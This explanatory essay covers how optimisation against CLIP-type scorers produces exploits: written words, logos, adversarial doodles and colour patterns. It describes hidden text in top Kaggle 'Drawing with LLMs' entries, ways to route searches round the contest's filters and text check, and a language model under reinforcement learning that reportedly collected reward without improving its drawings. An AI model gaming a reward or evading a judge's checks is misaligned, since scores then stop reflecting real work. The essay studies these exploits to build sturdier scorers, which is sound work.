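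Adversarial fine-tuning of the scorer doesn't prevent words from the prompt from appearing in the image either. Ganz and Elad used CLIPAG, their fine-tuned version of CLIP, to adjust pixels directly for 1,000 steps, with augmented views but no strokes or image generator. The image for "The tower in town has a clock displayed on it" included the words "town" and "tower", and the image for a prompt about a vibrant fiesta included an attempt at the word "fiesta".

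Words raise the score because CLIP responds to the name of a thing much as it responds to the thing itself. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines individual units inside CLIP. OpenAI's summary describes one unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, and by activating it the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. They called this kind of trick a typographic attack and found that handwriting on paper often works too.

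The effect is large, especially in OpenAI's models. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Each model had to choose between the object and the word. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the object in 99% of 1,162 photographs when the writing was covered up, but in only 40% when it was visible. Across 99 models of this type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes reduced it more. Models that discuss images in conversation were also vulnerable, but GPT-4o, from 2024, lost less than 3 points.

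CLIP can also recognise words that it has probably never seen. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, rendered 20,000 random strings of letters as images and had CLIP match each image to its string among all 20,000. It picked the right string 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. A search could therefore raise its score by writing almost any prompt in the image, including an invented name.

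Crops and warps do little to stop this exploit. A tilted or slightly stretched "Yeti" still spells "Yeti", and the word is fairly likely to survive even in a corner of the page. In Gonsalves's program, the warp usually leaves a white margin around the drawing, and the crop then removes mostly that margin.

A written word can still influence CLIP after a deliberate attempt to disrupt it. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted handwritten labels onto small photographs, then searched for slight pixel changes that would make CLIP choose a category matching neither the photograph nor the label. The attack easily succeeded when it could change the whole image. When it could change only the label's pixels, with the same limit on the size of each change, it often failed and CLIP still responded to the word. Fort notes that this may be partly because the label covers a small area.

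### How often words appear, and a penalty for them

Materzyńska and colleagues come closest to measuring how often CLIP-guided search produces text. They used VQGAN-CLIP to make 1,000 images from English words and 1,000 from random strings, then ran a text detector on them. They repeated this with two altered versions of CLIP's score, one that mainly measures spelling and one that mostly ignores it. Text detection differed by about 25% between ordinary CLIP and the spelling version, and by about 55% between the two altered versions. If these are percentage points, ordinary CLIP produced detectable text about 30 points more often than the version that mostly ignores spelling.

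That gap may be smaller for typical prompts. The search is more likely to spell out a single word than a description of a scene, and it can only depict the letters of a random string such as "vfnpcd".

The images also show that using an image generator doesn't prevent written text. Materzyńska and colleagues got visible letters with the prompts "peas", "time", "focus" and "police", although Frans and colleagues had said that a search over VQGAN's inputs couldn't write text. The method that Crowson and colleagues describe includes augmentation, so the letters probably appeared despite augmentation.

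Frans and colleagues tried to discourage words with a negative prompt, which is a second piece of text that the drawing should not match. For a prompt c and a negative prompt n, the search raises

s(x, c) − 0.3 × s(x, n)

averaged over the views as usual. Without the penalty, the drawing for "Hashtag" contained the word "hashtag" many times. With "Words and text" as the negative prompt and the same starting curves, it contained fewer words, but some remained.

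The penalty in the formula may be too small to remove written words. Suppose that writing "hashtag" raises the match with the prompt by 0.03 and the match with "Words and text" by 0.05. At a weight of 0.3, the penalty is 0.015, so the word still adds 0.015 to the total. To cancel the gain, the word would have to raise the match with the negative prompt by 0.10, which is a large change on CLIP's narrow scale. A heavier penalty would help, but it would also increase the gain from exploiting the second score. The search could keep the words and add marks that lower the drawing's match with "Words and text".

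Penalising "Purple" and "Red" turned a torii gate, the entrance to a Japanese shrine, mostly green, but many other negative prompts had a negligible effect. Frans and colleagues couldn't find a general negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that reliably improved the results. This is unsurprising if CLIP is used to measure quality, since an exploit already gets a high CLIP score.

### Is a legible word a fair answer?

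Whether letters in a drawing count as an exploit depends on the prompt. Letters belong in a drawing of a stop sign, and a drawing of "Hashtag" could reasonably include some, but a drawing of a yeti normally wouldn't have a caption. In Pictionary, writing the answer is cheating even though everyone can read it, because the task is to draw.

Fort argues that a written label shouldn't count as a traditional adversarial attack, and one experiment supports this view by showing that labels can be legitimate evidence for classifying an image. When Fort pasted the correct category name onto each of 10,000 test photographs, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87% to 100%.

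Text in an ordinary photograph is often good evidence of what the photograph shows. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned to confuse words with objects because text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names. But the word "bakery" above a shop is good evidence of a bakery because nobody put it there to raise a CLIP score. Once a search can add the word for that purpose, the word is weak evidence of what the rest of the picture shows.

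A practical test is to cover the letters and ask people whether the drawing still fits the prompt. The word "Yeti" is harmless if people can still recognise a yeti without it, but it was an exploit if only scribbles remain. A CLIP-type judge shouldn't replace people unless the letters are covered for it too, because the word would also help it pick the right prompt. The test matters in competitions as well, since some entries in a 2025 Kaggle drawing contest contained hidden text.

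### Copies, logos and associated symbols

CLIPDraw also often draws several instances of its subject in different styles, according to Frans and colleagues. The prompt "A realistic painting of a sailboat" produced many sailboats on an ocean, and adding "many sailboats" as a negative prompt reduced them to one.

One hypothesis is that random crops are the cause, for the same reason that small crops would favour a page of small cats, but this is less plausible for large crops. A square crop that keeps more than a quarter of the picture always includes the centre, so at least part of a single boat in the middle will appear in every such crop. Gonsalves's crops are all far larger than that. Copies help much more when crops keep less than a quarter of the picture, because no single point is then in every crop.

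The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from CLIPstyler, a program that repaints a photograph in a style described in words. It compares the description with patches of the result as well as with the whole picture. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *SpectralCLIP*, show that with the style "pop art" it spreads the word "pop", red lips and faces over the image. They attribute this to scoring many patches, which fits the idea that every region has to match the text by itself. Confirming the cause would require a run without patch scoring, because CLIP might reward stray lips and faces even when it scores only the whole image.

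Other evidence suggests that random crops alone aren't enough to produce copies. In the comparison by Frans and colleagues, VQGAN-CLIP tended to produce a single object, although its usual recipe includes random crops. Its generator was trained on natural images, which may favour one main subject. CLIPDraw's starting curves cover the whole page, and nearby curves anywhere on it can form a small boat. CLIP may also score several boats higher than one, in which case copies would appear even without cropping.

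An experiment could separate these explanations by varying only the minimum crop size, from 10% of the picture to the whole of it, and keeping the prompts, starting curves and perspective warp the same. If people counted fewer boats as the crops grew larger, that would support the hypothesis. If they counted just as many in drawings made without cropping, something other than cropping would be the cause.

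Xu and colleagues reduced repeated marks without changing the augmented views. CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder ends with 50 vectors, one for each of the 49 squares of the image and one that summarises the whole. They treat these vectors as a sequence and split it into waves of different frequencies, as an audio program does with sound. They then delete the frequencies that match the spacing of the unwanted marks and compute the score from what remains. In a study with 30 people, the filtered version received 74% of preferences for freedom from stray marks and 55% for overall quality. Somebody still has to look at sample results for each style and choose which frequencies to delete.

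Logos and symbols survive cropping and tilting for much the same reason words do. Designers make logos easy to recognise at different sizes and angles. For "Fast Food", CLIPDraw drew hamburgers and a McDonald's logo, along with two joggers in a race. It drew smiling faces and fireworks for "Happiness", and a figure like a monk for "Enlightenment". For "A painting of a starry night sky", it included the painter and the canvas.

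Most people would probably accept the hamburgers and perhaps the logo. The joggers depend on a second meaning of "fast" that the prompt hardly suggests, though a viewer might enjoy the joke. Other associations are worse. OpenAI reports a unit in CLIP that responds to the Middle East and is associated with terrorism, so a drawing of a place in that region could score higher by including a symbol that many viewers would find offensive. Frans and colleagues warn that CLIPDraw's symbols reflect the training data and not necessarily human culture. Augmentation can't correct this because CLIP makes the same association in every view.

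### Strokes that fool CLIP from many angles

Words and logos already survive most alterations, but a search can also make a meaningless pattern survive them. The standard method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Given an image x and a wrong category y, it looks for an altered image x′ that makes this as large as possible:

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

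The first term is the log-probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong category, averaged over random alterations t. The second term, weighted by λ, is a penalty for visible differences between the altered image and the original, also averaged over the alterations. Removing the penalty and replacing the log-probability with CLIP's similarity gives the augmented score. CLIPDraw therefore performs the same calculation as a method for building robust adversarial images, except that it starts with random curves and has no original image to stay close to.

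Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle, then photographed it 100 times from different positions. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong category in 16 and a turtle in only 2. A baseball with a pattern for "espresso" got that label in 59 of 100 photographs and the correct one in 10. The classifier identified both objects correctly in every photograph when they had their normal surfaces.

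In most of the photographs where the classifier did not give an object the label the attack intended, it still got the object wrong, often choosing a related label. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver" and "holster", and the baseball was sometimes labeled "coffee" or "bakery". The patterns may therefore have contained features shared by many images of guns or of coffee, even though people still saw a turtle and a baseball.

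Athalye and colleagues conclude that random alterations are not a secure defence, because an attacker can include them in the search. In CLIP-guided drawing, the search always includes them. Augmentation helps only to the extent that a recognisable drawing is easier to find than an exploit that works across the augmented views.

*Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) comes closest to testing this with strokes. It uses the same kind of differentiable renderer as CLIPDraw and attacks the same version of CLIP. The attack draws six thin black Bézier curves over a photograph to make CLIP classify it as a particular wrong subject. Each curve has four control points, so 48 coordinates define the whole doodle.

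In the first test, without random warps or any limit on the inked area, the attack made CLIP choose the intended wrong category in 76 of 100 cases. When any wrong category counted, it succeeded in 199 of 200. Using only a few simple strokes therefore doesn't prevent exploits, although changing CLIP's label for a photograph should be easier than fooling it on a blank page.

Nara and Matsui then tested whether the doodles would still work if people redrew them. They took one photograph of each of ten animals and tried to make CLIP classify it as each of the other nine, for 90 cases. During the search, they applied random perspective warps to the strokes, but not to the photograph beneath, to imitate hand-copying errors. They also penalised the area covered by ink. The search succeeded in 78 cases. Four students, who didn't know the intended animals, copied these doodles on a tablet, and 44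 of the copies (56%) still fooled CLIP.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the warps, with the ink penalty switched off in both conditions.

| Random warps during the search | Computer's doodles that fooled CLIP | Redrawn doodles that fooled CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No | 81 of 90 | 23 |
| Yes | 76 of 90 | 50 |

The warps, which also make CLIPDraw's pictures recognisable, made the original attack slightly less successful but more than doubled the number of redrawn doodles that worked. Among doodles that fooled CLIP in their original form, 28% of those from the search without warps still worked when redrawn, compared with 66% of those from the search with warps. People copied both sets about equally accurately, and the doodles covered similar areas, so the difference seems to come from their shapes.

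Augmentation also made the exploits more recognisable. A doodle meant to get a spider classified as a fish was a mess without warps, but looked more like a sketch of a fish when warps were used. Another, meant to get an elephant classified as a fox, had clearer lettering with warps. Warps seem to favour shapes and words over arbitrary marks, which helps explain why augmentation works so well in CLIPDraw. In an attack on a photograph, however, the sketch of a fish is still an exploit because the photograph still shows a spider.

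Other doodles depended on shapes that are harder to explain. Two strokes on a bird's head and a triangle on its body with two lines inside made CLIP choose "butterfly". The same marks still fooled CLIP when Nara and Matsui drew them imprecisely by hand on other photographs of birds. They didn't work when rotated by a large angle or drawn on other animals, and neither did a plain sketch of a butterfly.

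Penalising ink made the doodles smaller without making the computer's attacks less successful. In one case the inked area fell from 11% of the image to 6.4%. Some doodles became simple sketches, and one meant to turn an elephant into a dog became something close to the word "dog". Limiting ink can push a search towards writing because a short word takes few strokes.

### Properties that the views don't change

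A search can exploit any image property that its augmentations don't change. CLIPDraw's crops and warps don't change colour, and an experiment with greyscale images suggests how much this could matter. *FoCLIP* searched for images that CLIP would match to several prompts at once, then removed their colour. The fooling images' CLIP scores fell by 63.2% on average, while those of the original images fell by only 8.5%. At those rates, a fooling image that scored 0.66 would drop to about 0.24, and a genuine picture that scored 0.30 would drop to about 0.27.

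*FoCLIP* suggests that CLIP relies heavily on colour when it matches images to text. The arithmetic of greyscale conversion may also contribute. A common formula adds 30% of a pixel's red value, 59% of its green and 11% of its blue. If a search raises red by 0.02 and lowers green by 0.01, the grey value rises by only 0.006 − 0.0059 = 0.0001. A pattern made of many such changes could raise the score in colour but nearly vanish in greyscale.

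The search adjusted pixels and its objective included no crops or warps, so the result doesn't show that colour exploits survive augmentation. It does suggest an easy way to check CLIPDraw's finished drawings, by converting them to greyscale and scoring them again. A large fall in score wouldn't always mean that the search had exploited colour, since a drawing of a sunset loses real information without it. It would help to compare the fall with the fall for genuine drawings of the same subject.

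*FoCLIP* uses the difference to detect adversarial images. Its detector flags an image if removing the colour lowers the score by more than both a set amount and a set proportion. The detector was 91% accurate on images from 25 ImageNet categories. The two thresholds seem to have been set using the same images, so accuracy on new ones could be lower. *FoCLIP* also notes that the detector may not work for other attacks, especially those whose images score only a little higher than the originals.

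Other alterations left out of the search could serve as checks in the same way. *FoCLIP* suggests JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and swapping the colour channels. The best checks are of a different kind from the alterations used in the search. The printed turtle fooled the classifier in real photographs even though the search had used only a rough simulation of cameras, lighting and printing. A pattern built for one set of warps may likewise survive slightly different warps, so passing that test would be weak evidence that the drawing isn't adversarial.

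The check loses most of its value once the search includes the same alteration. If half the views are in greyscale, the search will favour drawings that score well without colour, whether or not people can recognise them. *FoCLIP* argues that an attacker who tried to evade its detector would have to accept a lower score, but doesn't test this. The fooling digits that Nguyen and colleagues evolved were already greyscale. Athalye and colleagues included errors in printed colour in their search, and their objects still fooled the classifier. Greyscale views would probably remove exploits that need colour and leave those that depend on patterns of light and dark.

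Adding an augmentation to the search can remove a known exploit, while reserving it to check the drawings can reveal exploits that nobody has noticed. It makes sense to use some augmentations in the search and reserve others. However, a programmer who keeps changing the settings until the drawings pass the reserved check is in effect using that check in the search, only more slowly.

A written word usually stays legible after greyscale, blur and compression, so they can't expose it. A better check is to score the drawing with a version of CLIP that mostly ignores spelling. Materzyńska and colleagues made one by projecting CLIP's vectors onto directions that carry little information about letters. The projection cut CLIP's accuracy at matching images of real words to the right text from 76% to 1.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 57% to 50%. A drawing that depends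 on written words should therefore lose far more of its score than one that depends on its picture. Xu and colleagues also tried the projection as part of the scorer in CLIPstyler. It reduced the stray words, but they needed their frequency filter to reduce the lips and faces as well.

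## The 2025 Kaggle drawing contest

In 2025 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran a contest called "Drawing with LLMs" (large language models). Entrants wrote programs that turned short descriptions into vector drawings, and learned models scored the results. The scoring code altered every drawing before the models received it, in a routine labelled in the code as a set of defences, and penalised readable text. CLIST, a website that tracks programming contests, dates the contest to 27 May 2025 and lists an entrant in 1,227th place, so more than a thousand entrants were trying to raise the same defended score.

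### The task

Ansah describes an entry and the contest rules in *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*. A program received a description, such as "purple pyramids spiraling around a bronze cone", and had to return a drawing in SVG, a text format that lists shapes with their positions and colours. Each drawing could be at most 10,000 bytes and use only approved shapes and settings. It couldn't contain an embedded photograph or load anything from outside. The program had five minutes for each drawing and nine hours for all of them. If one drawing broke the rules, the whole submission failed.

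These limits restrict drawings more than CLIPDraw does. CLIPDraw's usual 256 curves would leave 39 bytes for each curve, too few for its 11 to 15 numbers and the code around them, so entrants had to use fewer or simpler shapes. They had time to search, because a CLIPDraw run takes a minute or two, well within the five-minute limit.

### Three judges and one score

The first judge was the 10-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about images. For each drawing, it received several multiple-choice questions that the drawing program had never been given. The two example questions in the scoring code are whether there is a red circle (yes or no) and which shape is present (square, circle, triangle or hexagon). The score for each question is the probability the model assigns to the correct option, and the question score, Q, is the average over all the questions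 about that drawing. Guessing would score 0.375 on the two example questions, and a misleading drawing could score lower.

The second judge predicted how attractive people would find the drawing. It used the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 to turn the drawing into a vector, scaled the vector to length 1 and passed it through a small five-layer network trained on people's ratings. The layers have no nonlinear step between them, so together they amount to a single weighted sum. Dividing by 10 gives the aesthetic score:

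A = (w · g(x) / ‖g(x)‖ + b) / 10

Here g(x) is CLIP's vector for the image x, and w and b are fixed. The formula doesn't include the description. Raising A means raising the cosine similarity between the drawing and w, so this judge worked like a CLIP scorer with one fixed prompt. An entrant who found a feature that raised A could try it in every drawing, whatever the subject.

PaliGemma 2 was also the third judge, this time with an instruction to transcribe any text in the drawing. The first four characters carried no penalty, and each additional character divided the score by about 2.7. A drawing of a stop sign could therefore include the word "STOP" without lowering its score. If the model transcribed "BAKERY" from a sign above a shop, the drawing kept only 14% of its score.

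With n transcribed characters, the final score for a drawing was

1.25 × Q × A / (0.25 × Q + A) × min(1, e^(4 − n))

The first part is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. When Q and A are equal, a small gain in Q raises the mean four times as much as the same gain in A. For a drawing with Q = 0.81 and A = 0.64, the mean is 0.648 / 0.8425, or about 0.77. The table shows the effect of changing one of the numbers.

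| Question score | Aesthetic score | Characters read | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.50 | 4 or fewer | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | 0.64 | 4 or fewer | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 4 or fewer | 0.83 |
| 0.81 | 0.64 | 7 | 0.04 |

An entrant's result was the average score over all the drawings. CLIST lists a score of 0.63 for 243rd place. Raising the aesthetic score A from 0.50 to 0.64 would add 0.05, about a third of the gap between 0.63 and 0.77. An aesthetic score of 0.64 also looks high for a drawing made of simple shapes. In Ganz and Elad's experiment, a similar rating model gave CLIPDraw's augmented drawings an average of 4.14 out of 10.

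### Six filters and one random draw

The scoring code first turned each drawing into an image of 384 by 384 pixels. Before passing it to the question judge and the aesthetic judge, the code altered it in six steps:

1. A random crop cut up to 3% from each side, which is between 0 and 11 pixels, and stretched the rest back to full size.
2. JPEG compression at a high quality setting (95) discarded some very faint detail.
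3. A median filter replaced every pixel with the middle value of the 81 pixels in the 9 by 9 square around it.
4. A low-pass filter split the image into waves and deleted those that repeat more often than about every 4 pixels.
5. A bilateral filter averaged each pixel with its close neighbours, giving more weight to those of similar colour. This smooths faint texture and leaves strong edges alone.
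6. A second round of JPEG compression, at quality 92, discarded a little more detail.

The median filter is the harshest of these. It erases a straight vertical line 4 pixels wide, which fills at most 36 of the 81 pixels in any 9-by-9 square, but keeps a line 5 pixels wide, which can fill 45. Faint speckle and tangles of hairlines, which many texture exploits use, mostly disappear at this step, so the low-pass filter mostly just softens edges. A cat's whiskers disappear too, so even entrants who weren't attempting exploits had good reason to check how their drawings looked after filtering.

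Only the crop is random. It trims each side by one of 12 amounts, which allows 20,736 different crops, but they are all similar because each keeps at least 89% of the picture and moves its centre by at most 6 pixels. In Gonsalves's program, the crop keeps between 70% and 90% after a perspective warp has tilted the drawing. The contest's defence was therefore mostly one fixed blur, applied after a small random shift.

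The code also scored each drawing on a single crop, whereas CLIPDraw averages over eight views at every step. Using one crop made each score noisier but no higher on average, and the noise partly cancelled out over all of an entrant's drawings. Scoring every drawing on 50 crops would have made the ranking fairer, but exploits would have raised scores just as much on average. Entrants who wanted a drawing that scored well on any crop could average over crops in their own search.

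For the text check, the code started again from the unfiltered image. It made a new random crop of up to 5% from each side, compressed the result once at quality 90 and left out the other filters. PaliGemma 2 therefore looked for text in a sharper image than the one it answered questions about. This is a sensible choice for ordinary small lettering, which the filters would make harder to read.

### What the top five did

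In *SVG Diffusion*, the fourth-place entrant, who publishes code as clarkkev, says that the first- and second-place entrants hid text in their drawings, and that those in third and fifth place found ways to optimize the aesthetic score directly. By this account, clarkkev's entry was the only one in the top five that didn't "attack" the metrics. The account makes clarkkev look good, but its claims are specific, and each fits a weakness visible in the scoring code.

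Hidden text helps an entry if it sways the model's answers about the filtered image and the same model fails to transcribe it from the sharper one. Written words are a familiar exploit against CLIP, and the contest's organisers clearly anticipated them, since they dedicated a judge to detecting text. The penalty for detected text is severe. If hidden text raises Q from 0.81 to 1.00 while A stays at 0.50, the final score rises from 0.72 to 0.83. But if the text check reads seven characters in more than about 14% of the drawings, the penalties outweigh that gain. The top two entrants must therefore have escaped the check most of the time.

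The possible gain from text, 0.11 in this example, is about twice the gain from raising A to 0.64. That could be why the two entries with hidden text finished above the two that worked on the aesthetic score, though four entries are too few to establish it.

The aesthetic judge was probably the easier target. An entrant could compute A exactly for any candidate drawing, since it depends only on the image and a model anyone can download. Estimating Q required guessing the questions and running a much larger model. The aesthetic judge was also the same kind of scorer that CLIPDraw optimizes against, so CLIPDraw's method of adjusting shapes by gradient carried over.

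The filters hindered that method, but an entrant could get round them by putting approximations of the filters inside the search. Some of the real filters don't give gradients that a search can use. JPEG compression rounds its numbers, so moving a shape slightly usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, and the derivative is zero. A smooth approximation of the filter gives a usable gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had used the same idea in 2018 against image classifiers protected by JPEG compression. Its attack ran the real filter when computing the classifier's output, but treated the filter as leaving the image unchanged when computing derivatives. A gradient-free search wouldn't need an approximation, because it could run the contest's own filter code and use the resulting scores.

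When the search for an exploit includes the filters, it drops the features that the filters would erase and keeps those that survive all six steps. Perspective warps had a similar effect on Nara and Matsui's doodles.

### Optimization without an attack

The fourth-place entry also used optimization. It first generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which clarkkev had trained further to produce clean pictures in the style of vector art. The training method, DRaFT, adjusts a generator by following the gradient of a reward back through the steps that produce the image. The program then converted each image into a rough SVG and refined the shapes with diffvg, the differentiable renderer that CLIPDraw uses.

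Unlike its neighbours, this entry used the reward to tune an image generator, which had already learned from a huge number of ordinary pictures, before the program received any of the contest's descriptions. When the program later adjusted individual shapes, it had a complete picture to copy. Presumably it compared the drawing with that picture, in which case a stray mark would have made the match worse. Fourth place out of more than 1,200 suggests that an entrant could do very well this way. It also suggests that the scoring rewarded three other approaches more, or at least that exploits made up for those entries' weaknesses elsewhere.

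Exploits can also arise while an entrant is training a model, before the contest's judges are involved. Ansah trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, to write SVG code directly, and reports that it occasionally learned to collect reward without improving the drawings. The reward scheme makes this plausible. The model could earn up to 1 point for using the right markers around its reasoning and its answer, 0.5 for putting them in the right order, 0.5 for staying under 10,000 bytes and 1 for opening and closing the SVG code correctly. Only one more point depended on the picture, through its similarity to the prompt as measured by BLIP, one of the models that Freiberger and colleagues fooled. If these points were simply added up, a correctly formatted blank page would earn 3 of the 4 available.

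Ansah says that the problem arose early in training. The likely reason is the training method, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every answer is correctly formatted, they all earn the same 3 points, so only similarity to the prompt determines which ones are reinforced.

### Repairing the text check

The contest's clearest design fault is that its two uses of PaliGemma 2 worked from different versions of each drawing. This allowed a drawing to contain text in one version but not the other. The obvious fix is to run the text check on both versions and apply the larger penalty, which requires one more transcription per drawing.

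That would narrow the gap without closing it. The text check counts only the characters that the model writes out, but a half-legible word that it doesn't transcribe could still greatly shift the probabilities of the few fixed answers that the question judge compares. A stricter check could measure this influence directly, for example by asking the same questions again with any suspicious region covered and seeing how far Q falls.

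Repeated random crops would also be more useful for the text check than elsewhere in the score. Taking the lowest of several scores works poorly for judging a picture's subject, since a harmless crop can cut the subject off, but a drawing that spells out its answer in any crop is suspect. If the check read each drawing on eight independent crops and applied the worst result, text that went undetected on 90% of crops would go undetected on all eight only 43% of the time. In the earlier example, hiding text stops being worthwhile once 14% of such drawings are detected. To stay below that rate with eight crops, the text would have to go undetected on about 98% of individual crops.

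Changing the filters seems less likely to be a lasting fix. A stronger blur would erase more of each non-adversarial drawing, and entrants could include it in their search as easily as the old one. Secret filters would work for longer, but entrants could still use public leaderboard scores to tune their drawings to them. A secret filter would be most useful if the organisers applied it once, to the final entries, after submissions had closed.

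### The missing comparison

Every entrant faced the same filters, so the results can't show how much the filters helped. Without them, hundreds of entrants might have covered their drawings in fine speckle that raised the aesthetic score, and the leaders may have turned to text and sturdier features only because the filters had blocked that simpler method. It is equally possible that the leaders would have made much the same drawings against an undefended scorer, because those exploits raised the score most with or without filters. The ranking is also weak evidence of how common exploits were, since clarkkev describes five entries and top-ranked entrants are the most likely to have found something that the scorer overvalues.

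A proper test of the filters would run one search program twice on the same descriptions, once with the filters in the scoring and once without. Rescoring the submitted drawings without the filters wouldn't be enough, because their makers may have designed them with the filters in mind. People could answer the contest's multiple-choice questions about both sets of drawings, and the experimenters could compare their accuracy with PaliGemma 2's. If the model did much better than people on the drawings made without filters, but only slightly better on the others, the filters would have proved useful.

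## Hardening the reward model itself

Crops, warps and filters change only the scorer's input. Developers can instead retrain the scorer to depend less on features a search can exploit. The usual method is adversarial fine-tuning, in which developers alter a trained model's inputs to cause errors and then train it to give the right answer anyway.

### Training against an attacker

Ganz and Elad made CLIPAG this way. For each training image x with caption c, they looked for the small change δ that did most to spoil the match, then adjusted the image encoder to restore it. With θ standing for the encoder's weights, the problem is

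min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.5 of (1 − s(x + δ, c)) ]

where the sum runs over all the image-caption pairs. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. One round goes as follows:

1. The program computes how each pixel value affects the match between the image and its caption.
2. It moves the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the match. If the total change is now longer than 1.5, it shrinks the change back to that length.
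3. It repeats this until it has taken five attack steps.
4. It adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch.

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A length of 1.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a CLIP input, changes each value by 0.0039, or about one brightness step out of 255. Research on robust models normally allows much larger changes. Ganz and Elad kept the limit low because they wanted useful gradients more than a secure model and worried that harsher training would erase much of what CLIP had learned.

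CLIPAG also freezes the text encoder, which roughly halves the number of weights to train and makes training more stable. Because the encoder is frozen, every prompt's vector stays the same, so CLIPAG can replace CLIP in a drawing program without further adjustment.

Training runs five attack steps and one update for each image, so it takes about six times as much compute per image as ordinary fine-tuning. But developers only do this training once, whereas a program that relies on eight views has to process all eight at every step of every drawing.

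### Why the gradients start to look like pictures

A rough calculation suggests that this training discourages CLIP from relying on faint features spread across the whole image. Suppose CLIP recognises a cat partly by the outline of its ears, which changes 500 pixels by 0.3 in all three colours. That change has a length of 0.3 × √1,500, or about 11.6, so an attack of length 1.5 can remove only 13% of it. Suppose CLIP also relies on a faint texture that changes every value in the image by 0.002, which has a length of 0.78. The attack can erase the texture with about half of its permitted length and use the rest to add nearly the opposite texture.

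A scorer that relies on texture does badly on attacked images, so training on them shifts its reliance towards larger features such as ears. The gradient shows which pixel changes the score responds to. Once the score responds mostly to large, connected features, following the gradient draws those features, which people can recognise.

Ganz and Elad also averaged ordinary CLIP's output over many noisy copies of an image, without retraining the model. Judging by eye, they found that this made the gradients somewhat more readable, but that fine-tuning did better.

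In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues hypothesize a similar explanation, that features that survive an attack are probably closer to what a picture means and that adversarial training suppresses the rest. In support, they cite evidence that hardened models rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do.

They also tested whether hardening brings CLIP closer to human judgement. One of their fine-tuning methods uses no captions. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image, with each pixel value changed by up to 4/255, nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean image. The test used NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. Ordinary CLIP (ViT-B/32) agreed with them on 85.1% of the questions, and the hardened version on 91.1%.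 When an attacker altered the reference picture, ordinary CLIP's accuracy fell to zero and the hardened model's to 71.8%.

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues found this when they had the same models classify photographs, so hardening can still reduce accuracy on other tasks despite the gain on NIGHTS.

Their most useful experiment for judging scorers is a reconstruction test. They started with an almost plain grey image and, without using augmented views, adjusted its pixels until a model gave it the same vector as a target photograph. They then compared each result with its target using other models, including DINO, which learned from images without captions. The table gives the average cosine similarity for 100 photographs.

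| Model that guided the search | Judged by the same model | Judged by DINO | Judged by hardened DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CLIP hardened without captions | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| CLIP hardened with category labels | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

All three searches scored almost perfectly on the scorer they used, but only those with hardened scorers produced images with any similarity to the photographs under DINO. Even a hardened scorer shouldn't be used to evaluate the images from its own search. In the middle column, the images' similarity was 1.00 under the hardened scorer but less than half of that under a held-out judge.

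The searches could move up to a distance of 100 from the grey starting image. The training attacks could change each value by at most 4/255, which amounts to a distance of only about 6. Hardening therefore helped with images much further from their starting point than any training attack was from its photograph. This matters for drawing programs, which start from random curves.

### Hardening and views together

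Hardening the model and using augmented views work better together than either does alone. When Croce and colleagues searched for images to match a text prompt without views, ordinary CLIP produced mostly noise, while the hardened models produced recognisable subjects. Using 32 views improved both sets of images, and the hardened models' images were still cleaner. Combining CLIPAG with views also gave the best results in Ganz and Elad's CLIPDraw test.

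CLIPAG's reliance on augmented views led the same two researchers to develop CLIP-JEM. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) argue that if a scorer still needs augmentation, the gradient from a single view isn't informative enough. CLIP-JEM keeps the adversarial training and adds a second kind. The program takes a caption, starts from random pixels and searches for an image that the current model scores highly. It then trains the model to score that image below the real photograph. The search is repeated as the model changes, so that it can find new weaknesses.

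CLIPAG's training covers small changes to photographs. CLIP-JEM's training also covers images that a search produces from scratch, which is closer to what a drawing program does.

The comparison used 30,000 captions, with the same network design and training setup for both methods. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. The last column shows how well the images match their captions, as scored by ordinary CLIP.

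| Scorer in the search | Augmented views | FID | Similarity × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |

CLIP-JEM without views produced much more realistic images than CLIPAG with views, although the latter had the highest similarity. Ganz and Elad's explanation is that views can lead to images that fit the text very closely but look unreal. FID would be a poor measure for drawings, since a good sketch of a cat doesn't look like a photograph. Ganz and Elad also used CLIP-JEM in CLIPDraw without views and got clearly better drawings than with ordinary CLIP, but they based that comparison on examples.

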